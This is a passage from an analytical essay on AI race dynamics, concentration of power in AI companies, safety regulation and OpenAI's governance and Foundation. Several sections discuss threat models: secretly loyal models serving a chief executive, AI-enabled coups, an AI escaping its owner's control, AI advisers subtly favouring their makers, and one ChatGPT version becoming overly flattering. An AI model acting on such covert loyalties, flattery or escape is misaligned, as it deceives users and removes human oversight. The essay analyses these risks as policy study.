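| 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 and 6 | 6 | 12 and 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 and 12 | 6 | 24 and 12 | 12 |
| 18 | 24 and 18 | 6 | 48 and 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 30 and 24 | 6 | 96 and 48 | 48 |

The follower reaches every level six months after the leader in both cases. But when the pace rises, the six-month lead covers eight times as much progress after two years. This makes the figures for open models look less reassuring. A model four months behind is only slightly worse at today's pace, but if progress were eight times as fast, it would be behind by nearly three years of today's progress.

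A gap like this doesn't have to last. If the leader's research slowed to today's pace, perhaps because new ideas became harder to find, the follower would go through the same fast period half a year later and the gap would shrink back to 6. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the follower, for instance by buying up the chips.

The follower might also be able to use the leader's AI for its own research. Both labs would then speed up and the gap would stay at 6, but after two years the follower could cover that distance in less than a month. So a lead compounds only if the leader keeps its best AI to itself, which means giving up sales. The leader could compromise by selling last year's model and using this year's internally.

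It is unclear whether AI progress has started to speed up. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The month before, his company had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

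Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term for AI that assists researchers, which is much weaker than AI that replaces them. The steady index is better evidence on whether a lead compounds, because a lead grows only if the pace does. But it covers only one lab, and a rival may have had different results.

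A faster pace at DeepMind wouldn't show that its lead was growing either, because OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI in their research and might have sped up too. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Because that range is so wide, today's close competition between several companies is weak evidence that competition will still be close in three years.

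### How a rich company could become a ruler

A company with a lasting lead would still have no courts, police or army. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, explains how it might come to rule anyway. The article starts from the premise that powerful people have always needed many others to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

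Dictators also depend on other people's cooperation. As Davidson's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold all the guns himself. Workers can strike, officials can stall or leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If obedient AI did all this work, a ruler could ignore what these people thought.

Hundreds of people help to build a leading model today, so anyone who wanted to make it secretly serve one person would have to get past colleagues who might notice and report it. If AI systems did the research and followed the chief executive's orders, few people would be left to object. Davidson, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, expects AI companies to lose this check early, because they know their own work well and would profit from automating it. A secretly loyal model would affect people outside the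 company once governments and armies came to depend on what the company built.

AI companies could also gain political power gradually through their wealth. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. Davidson thinks the industrial revolution helped democracy partly for this reason, and that AI could reverse the effect. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and few people had jobs, officials would have more reason to please the companies than the voters.

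This argument probably underrates voting. Pensioners produce little, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one even though much of the state's income stopped coming from ordinary taxpayers. The danger is greater if voters also can no longer see what is happening. Hadshar worries that people will come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them, and that events will move too fast for elections to keep up.

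In an extreme version, a company would grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined, and governments could not make it do anything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year, or 0.06% of world output. If its revenue doubled every year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3%, it would pass half of the combined total in about 11 years. If it grew by 30% a year instead, that would take about 32 years. A company could sustain such growth only if no rival, tax or law took away its advantage in that time.

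Many experts take the general worry seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. They gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the estimate doesn't mean that the experts saw a 10% chance of an AI dictatorship.

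### Governments can say no

The most obvious obstacle is government, which can tax a company, break it up, take it over or arrest its managers. AI companies are especially exposed because they need enormous buildings full of chips, which a government could easily locate if it wanted to shut them down. One such site, Colossus 1, draws about 300 megawatts. Epoch estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. All five are American, so the United States government could put pressure on them.

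Politicians, generals and rival executives would lose power if one company took over, so they have strong reasons to stop it. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but coups have almost never happened in mature democracies. Davidson replies that this may change if armed forces stop depending on soldiers who can refuse an order.

That dependence may last for some time, since AI can write software long before machines can replace soldiers or police. Hadshar cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for all occupations at 2116. AI has improved quickly since then. The long gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the researchers had no firm idea when people would become unnecessary. Governments may therefore have years to respond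 after a company takes a large lead, unless the AI itself speeds up building robots and weapons.

Leaders who wanted to seize power would also have to trust their AI. If they suspected that it had goals of its own, they might hesitate to give it control of an army. A rival six months behind might have AI good enough to expose or resist them. Seizing power this way would require a company to gain a large lead, decide to use it against its own country and succeed before anyone reacted. If each step had a 30% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but even 3% would be alarming for an event that might be permanent.

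States' power over firms protects the public less than it seems to, because the people who control the state could seize power themselves. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier. A head of government already commands the police and the army, and would need AI only to replace the people who might refuse orders. He could do that without winning the market or having the best AI in the world.

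Companies and officials might also work together. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which the United States, fearing that China will overtake it, merges its AI projects under a council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI that the council relies on for advice and security. When the president tries to block a merger that would strengthen the company, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up. The government keeps its legal power over the company, but officials stop using it because their information comes from the company's own AI.

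## Is the public safer with one developer or several?

The officials in Hadshar's scenario could have checked the leading company's forecasts if a rival had offered AI nearly as good, which is a reason to want several developers. But in most race models, including the 2013 one and Gan's, adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous. Merging the leading companies might therefore make a reckless launch less likely and unchecked power more likely, and breaking them up might do the reverse.

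### Splitting the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it moves more slowly and is less likely to reach AGI first. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to spend more on speed and less on safety.

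A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets, and each spends a fraction *x* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. Only a safe victory is worth anything to it. If a firm raises *x* by 1%, its chance of winning rises by (1 − 1/*n*)%, and the chance that its AI is safe falls by *x*/(1 − *x*)%. It stops when the two are equal, which gives

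*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

A single firm has no competitors, so it can spend almost everything on safety. The risk is 33% with two firms, 40% with three, and 44% with five, and it never exceeds 50% however many firms compete.

In this example, the largest gain in safety comes from removing the last rival, which also leaves the winner unchecked. Merging five firms into three would improve safety very little. Not every model has this pattern. In Gan's, going from three labs to two already cuts the risk from 75% to 53%.

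The number of firms also affects whether giving them more money and chips is dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, those resources can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A government that rationed chips in an industry with few firms could therefore make AI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

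### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached a very different result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who decide how much their AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A developer who is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without preventing a catastrophe, so all of them end up as loose as the one who cares most about winning. A single developer would be safer than two, but Polborn finds that adding rivals beyond two makes the race less reckless.

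In his model, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe −1 and winning π. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than risk ending mankind, which Polborn treats as π = 0. (Compton later went ahead because calculations put the risk slightly below three in a million, a precision that Polborn calls "pure fantasy".) If π is above zero, a developer keeps loosening restrictions until another 1% would lower everyone's chance of survival by at least

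α(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)) percent

where *N* is the number of developers and α is how decisively a stronger AI wins. The table gives this figure for α = 1. Higher figures mean a more reckless race.

| Developers | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

A developer with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it gains little by loosening its restrictions, while a catastrophe would hurt it just as much. But two is the worst number of developers only if π, which measures how much winning matters, is at most 1. If π is higher, three developers are more reckless than two.

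Polborn's result also takes the developers' characters as given. The most reckless developer sets the level of risk for everybody, so a new entrant more reckless than the rest would raise it. If 10% of possible developers were very reckless, the chance of having at least one would be 19% with two developers, 27% with three and 41% with five. This added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of more rivals.

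### Could everyone have one?

Herd's case for concentrated power is mostly a case against millions of people each having an obedient superintelligence, which is very different from a few large companies having one. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but Herd compares an AI that can invent weapons and build better AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. If millions of people had such an AI, the public would be safe only if it could defend against every kind of attack, including engineered viruses, tiny assassination drones and weapons nobody has thought of yet.

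This condition is hard to meet. If 20 kinds of attack could destroy a civilisation, and each independently has a 95% chance of being preventable, the chance that all 20 are preventable is only about 36%. And if one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, that would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

Somebody would therefore have to stop people from building these weapons. As computers and factories became smaller and easier to hide, this would require watching almost everything. Whoever did the watching would have the central power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. Herd accepts that many parties might share the monitoring, using encryption and AI inspectors that answer security questions and keep everything else private. But he finds the existing proposals badly lacking.

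Herd adds that he would be undecided between spreading AI and concentrating it if the only danger were how people used it. He also fears that an AI could escape its owner's control, and each additional person who builds a stronger one adds another chance of that happening. His argument doesn't apply to today's open-weight models, which he thinks probably make the world safer.

Cousin_it replies that defences improve along with threats. If somebody used AI to create a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the National Security Agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons, he adds, are easier to detect. He thinks ordinary people would use their AI mainly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful. He also points to India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, by his account,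 stopped at independence. That example supports making rulers answer to the people they rule, but it is weaker support for letting everybody own a dangerous technology.

When another participant objected that terrible weapons become easier to build over time, cousin_it answered that nuclear weapons still require a powerful country, and that powerful countries could always kill enormous numbers of people. He accepts that someone might invent a machine that can be built in a basement and used to hold the world to ransom. But he thinks this is far from certain, and he is much more confident that unaccountable rulers would be dangerous.

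Cousin_it is right that other things will also have changed by the time a new weapon appears, but a defence still has to be ready in time. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines remarkably quickly, but the virus killed well over a million people before most countries had any doses. An attacker could also release several viruses at once or wait until one had spread widely.

Defence has a much better record in cryptography. Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* notes that a slightly longer key adds little to the defender's work but multiplies the attacker's, and calls this extremely lucky. Nobody knows whether a given dangerous technology will resemble cryptography or viruses.

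Developers can influence the balance between attack and defense by choosing what to build first. If they use AI to strengthen computer security and vaccine production before others can use it for attacks, those attacks will do less harm. Windows on Theory suggests asking, before developing an application, whether the world would be more or less stable if everyone had it, including one's enemies. Open-weight models lag about half a year behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, so defenders with early access to a closed model have roughly that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model.

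But the argument for building defences first is partly an argument for central control, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Windows on Theory also predicts that defence will work only if responsible people direct the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. That condition could hold in a world with a few hostile users, but it might not if everyone had an equally powerful AI.

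### Rivals as a check

Several large companies could check one another without giving dangerous AI to everybody. If only one company had the best AI, investigators who suspected it of planting secret loyalties in its models would have to use weaker tools or the company's own AI. If the company had a close rival, they could use the rival's AI to inspect the models and look for signs of a plot.

Competition also encourages companies to release what they have built. Windows on Theory argues that a company far ahead would be tempted to keep its best models to itself and use them to train their successors. If two companies are evenly matched, the one that releases its model gains customers. Release exposes a model to uses that internal tests never cover, which is how OpenAI learned that one version of ChatGPT had become far too flattering. However, companies that hurry to release may skip tests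 they could have done beforehand.

Rivals don't always restrain each other peacefully. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in the TV series *House of the Dragon*. One family rules the world because it controls nearly all the dragons. When the family splits, both sides keep their dragons and the old balance of power collapses. Two countries with superintelligence might fight a war, though two companies probably wouldn't.

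Competition among several developers might also be short-lived. Herd expects the leader to sabotage the other projects on its own AI's advice. He thinks the United States and China are the pair most likely to stay level, because nuclear weapons would deter sabotage. If he is right, a period of close rivalry would involve more fighting and still lead to a single winner. But he assumes a very fast race, in which the leader can disable the others before they or the courts respond.

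### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Rules meant to make the AI race safer can also reduce the number of competitors. Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to big drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generics reach the market. It argues that such rules would protect the leading developers whatever Amodei's motives are.

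Required tests could help the leading companies even if a real danger justified them. If the tests cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Even a test that treated every model equally would be harder for open-weight models to pass, because their developers can't withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards.

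Some of the critics have interests of their own. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. They are venture capitalists who invest in such companies, and Masnick (2026) doubts their sincerity because Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, a large company. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports the view of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest because he has invested in Anthropic and might profit from an oligopoly.

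Even if the critics are right, that doesn't mean AI should have no safety rules. Pluralistic (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, discusses regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency meant to regulate them. Some economists consider this inevitable and conclude that governments should abolish regulation. Doctorow would rather stop companies from growing more powerful than the state. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, similarly notes that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

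A company can also support rules for selfish reasons other than shutting out start-ups. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common rules let a firm be careful without falling behind its rivals. A company with that motive would accept strict limits on itself and exemptions for small developers, while one that wanted to shut out start-ups would resist the exemptions. The specific rules a company supports are therefore better evidence of its aims than its general support for regulation.

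Exempting every small developer would also leave a gap in the rule. If Matsuoka is right about how cheaply developers will be able to imitate the leading models, a rule that applied only to expensive training runs would miss some dangerous models. Lawmakers could instead base the rule on what a model can do and pay for testing with public money, which would protect the public without making small companies bear the cost.

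### A few developers under common rules

Some arrangements might combine the safety of fewer developers with the checks that several provide. For example, a few private developers could keep competing for customers while obeying a common limit on research. This would reduce the pressure to skip precautions, and there would still be rivals who could expose a developer that abused its power.

Companies that meet to discuss safety may also agree on prices or join forces against outsiders. American companies say that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring against customers, makes them cautious about cooperating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of an investigation may deter useful joint research. By contrast, Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*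 (2026). Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A government could permit the first kind, attend the meetings and publish what the companies decided, without giving them a general exemption.

A common limit would also keep the leader ahead by law, and it would need inspectors to catch any company that secretly broke it.

An expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues proposed that developers form a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers, and police one another through it. Each company would have a reason to inspect the others, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. This could work well for a large cyberattack but would do less to prevent extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay for it.

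### An international project

Common rules within one country don't restrain a race between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that governments can sometimes regulate a race at home but find it much harder to regulate one beyond their borders. The United States, China and others could instead build superintelligence together. A shared project would remove each country's main reason to hurry, and each government would have staff on the project who could object if another tried to take control.

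A single joint project would also put the most powerful AI in one place. A thief, a faction of the staff or an alliance of member governments could try to seize it, with no rival project to resist them. Giving each member a veto over the AI's use would lower this danger but might leave the project unable to decide anything, which would tempt members to start their own secret projects.

The hardest part of international control may be getting started, because the leading country has to give something up before it can trust the others. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but planned to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A leader in AI would face the same choice, made harder because software is much easier to copy and hide than a uranium plant.

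### Public ownership

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. This would remove the pressure to satisfy shareholders, and voters could replace the officials in charge. But public laboratories might race with China just as hard, and according to the proposal, Chinese and open competitors are only months behind.

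Nationalisation would also put the best AI under the same control as the police and the army. An elected government is easier to remove than a private owner as long as elections work. But if a president wanted to stay in power illegally, the public would be safer with the AI in the hands of an independent company, which could refuse to let him use it.

A government could instead add a careful public developer and leave the private ones alone. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a public project that put safety before speed could also lead private firms to be more cautious. This would keep power more divided than nationalisation would. But a new developer would give thieves another target, and politicians might demand speed once the project fell behind.

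### Broad access under central safeguards

People don't need to own a powerful AI to benefit from it. Today they can pay to use most leading models, while the companies that run them block dangerous requests. This spreads many of the benefits without letting every user build a weapon. The operator can also withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

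But users depend on whoever runs the safeguards. The operator could spy on conversations, refuse to help a dissident or keep a better version for itself. Governments can also press the operator to limit access. The White House asked Anthropic not to give more users access to its Mythos model, apparently because of its cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The request may have been sensible, but an administration could use the same kind of pressure to keep AI from people it disliked.

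Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that universities can hardly use the leading systems that grew out of their own research. He prefers the example of the internet, which grew from open protocols although powerful companies had strong reasons to close it. That history suggests openness is good for innovation, but an AI model might help someone design a virus, which a communications protocol cannot do. A compromise would be to keep a new capability behind safeguards while defenders prepare, then release the model openly once wide access is reasonably safe.

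For the safeguards to be trustworthy, no company, hacker or head of state should be able to change them secretly, and the public should have some say in them. One participant in the debate between Herd and cousin_it suggested putting the servers on the Moon to prevent tampering, but admitted the idea was crazy. Independent inspectors and a requirement that several people approve any change would be a more practical start.

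### How much abuse would a safer race be worth?

Whether the public is safer with one developer depends on how much a monopoly would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much it would raise the risk that someone abuses the power. Suppose that with three developers there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and, if they avoid one, a 5% chance that someone seizes power. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If a single developer would lower the risk of catastrophe to 10%, the public would be safer with it only if the chance that it would then seize power was below about 16%. If it would lower the risk of catastrophe only to 18%, that limit would fall to about 7%.

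These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats both disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be far better than extinction should accept a higher chance of abuse, while someone who fears permanent rule by a sadist more than extinction should accept a lower one.

How widely AI should spread depends most on the balance between offence and defence. If one person with a powerful AI could kill millions before anyone responded, access would have to be limited. That would not require a monopoly, because three companies with strong safeguards could also limit access. Herd's argument is therefore much stronger against giving everyone an unrestricted superintelligence than against having several developers. It still counts somewhat against having several, because each could lose control of its AI.

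A developer with a large lead can spend longer on safety, but it may also be too strong for anyone to resist. At today's pace, a rival six months behind could probably still inspect the leader's models. If AI had greatly sped up research, the same six months would cover far more progress, and the rival might understand very little of what it found. In that case, having several developers would protect the public much less.

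Having several developers also protects the public only if they are independent of one another. If three companies take orders from the same president, they can check each other but not him. A single project would be less dangerous if courts and inspectors could examine it using AI from another source, and if the police and the army did not rely on the project. A government that wanted such a project would have to set up these checks before the project was far ahead, because after that whoever controlled it could refuse them.

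## Have AI firms kept their promises about money and control?

If outside checks have to be in place before an AI company pulls far ahead, the limits that companies have already accepted matter a great deal. Several founders tied their companies to a public purpose when little money was at stake. How they behaved once there was a fortune at stake is better evidence for or against the claim that they can be trusted than what they say about their motives. But keeping a promise proves little if the company gave up nothing to do so, so it matters who could have enforced each promise and what the company would have lost by complying.

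### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with no need to make money for shareholders. Its Delaware certificate of incorporation states that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and will seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". The founders also announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million.

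The words "when applicable" allowed OpenAI to keep its work secret, and it soon did. The ban on private gain was more serious, because the law requires a charity to use its assets for its purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to protect those assets.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

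OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a real concession, although few investments ever return 100 times their cost. Press reports in 2023 said OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. The public was supposed to receive the returns above the cap, but it had no part in negotiating the increase.

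### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the most direct answer any AI company has given to the race claim. OpenAI was worried about a late-stage race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the terms of the race models, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a careful rival.

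Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this clause, and OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are. It has never publicly applied the clause to anyone. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with a declared focus on safety, and its sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI, or that no single project is ahead. The conditions are so loose that OpenAI could compete until the race ends without clearly breaking its word.

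OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported at the time that the directors who had just fired Altman had approached Anthropic about a merger. No merger followed, and those directors lost control of OpenAI within days.

### The board that could fire Altman

When an interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 why people should trust him, he said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Unlike the charter's promise, the board's power to fire him was a legal right. The directors fired him five months later, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in.

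The employees had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. But they also had a fair complaint, since the directors had removed a popular leader and explained very little. It remains unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the firing. Fortune describes them as reportedly part of the reason, but a law firm that reviewed the matter for OpenAI's new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

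The episode weakens the case for relying on employees to restrain a company's leader. The chief executive's need for hundreds of skilled people, which earlier looked like a protection against abuse, protected him from his board. Competition weakened the board further, because Microsoft could immediately offer the whole staff jobs and computing power. A board that fires a chief executive for being reckless may therefore send him and his team to a rival.

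Jesse Fried, a law professor, objects to such boards for the opposite reason, that they are hard to remove. He told Fortune about the independent board that protected the social mission of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's after Unilever bought it. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in a dispute over that board's decisions. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" and had assumed that no one would copy it. He has a point about accountability, since OpenAI's directors answered to no voters or shareholders, but in practice they proved easy to remove.

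### The nonprofit almost loses control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed letting its for-profit arm run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and done charitable work. Investors had a strong interest in the change, and those who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

Former employees and charities objected to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. More importantly, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have sued to stop it. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to put a low price on what the nonprofit was giving up. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced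 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the final arrangement on October 28, 2025, in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the business. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

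The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because, under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and they need to own 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's products harm them.

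The attorneys general therefore asked for more before they allowed the deal. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must warn Delaware of major changes to its governance. Within a year, the Foundation needed at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

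That last condition mattered because the Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, was joining its board. The Foundation has met the minimum as long as he stays off the company's board.

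These conditions are the best protection in OpenAI's history, because public officials can enforce them and have shown they can change the company's plans. But enforcement depends on an attorney general learning of a breach and understanding it. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company's directors are also directors themselves.

### What the profit cap was worth

The restructuring also abolished the profit cap. Whether this helped or hurt the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI comes to be worth. As a simplification, suppose the old rules gave investors and staff the first $2 trillion of OpenAI's value and the nonprofit everything above that. The $2 trillion figure is invented, and the column for the new rules leaves out both the Foundation's right to extra shares and the dilution of its stake as OpenAI sells more shares.

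| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

If the capped claims come to *C*, the Foundation is better off with 26% as long as OpenAI is worth less than *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*. So it will have more to give than it would have had under the cap if OpenAI becomes one of the most successful companies in history, but far less if OpenAI takes over a large part of the world economy, which is the case the cap was designed for.

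In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. His description of the market is fair, since OpenAI lost its lead in sales the following year. But if no company is going to dominate, the cap would rarely have taken anything from investors. Some may have wanted it removed only because ordinary shares are easier to value and sell. Others presumably thought enormous profits were still possible and wanted their share.

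### $167 billion in shares, $41 million in grants

For years the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was tiny. Its tax return for 2024, filed by OpenAI, lists one employee and $4,433 in contributions. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it was the country's largest charity by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

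The OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing values its holdings on December 31, 2025 at about $167 billion. These consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year, equal to 0.025% of its year-end assets.

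Most of the money went to local groups for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the grants as OpenAI's largest outside charitable commitment so far, but a small fraction of the Foundation's wealth.

Judging the Foundation on 2025 alone would be unfair, because it received its stake at the end of October and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Its giving has since sped up. In March 2026 it announced a plan to give $1 billion. By early December it had approved about $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese technology report. This is 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025.

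A spokesperson said the Foundation's stake would support its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. That statement gives no timeline for spending the money. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, it spoke of an initial $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but it set no deadline. Spending that amount at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

No law requires the Foundation to give its money away quickly. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from this rule because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, the category that includes universities and hospitals. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how it has kept this status since the restructuring.

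Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation might do harm by weakening its control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares between them, so the Foundation could have to sell part of its stake. Regulators could speed up its giving without this side effect by negotiating a minimum payout for the Foundation alone.

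Leaders of other nonprofits told the Chronicle that the arrangement blurs the line between philanthropy and corporate power. They were unsettled that the Foundation had subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had earlier urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit much greater resources and to consult communities about how AI affects them. The company has certainly given the nonprofit much greater resources.

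The size of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI also gives directors a reason to accept more risk. If a safety decision cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $14 billion on paper, over 300 times what it gave away in 2025. A director could sincerely believe that $14 billion for curing diseases is worth a slightly riskier launch. The attorneys general ruled out this kind of trade-off when they told the company's directors to ignore shareholders' returns on safety questions. But they can't easily check what a director is thinking, and directors can more easily justify the trade-off to themselves because this shareholder is a charity.

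### Musk's attempt to enforce the original deal

Musk's lawsuit was the most prominent attempt to get a court to enforce the promises of 2015. At one stage he sought as much as $134 billion, but he lost because he sued too late.

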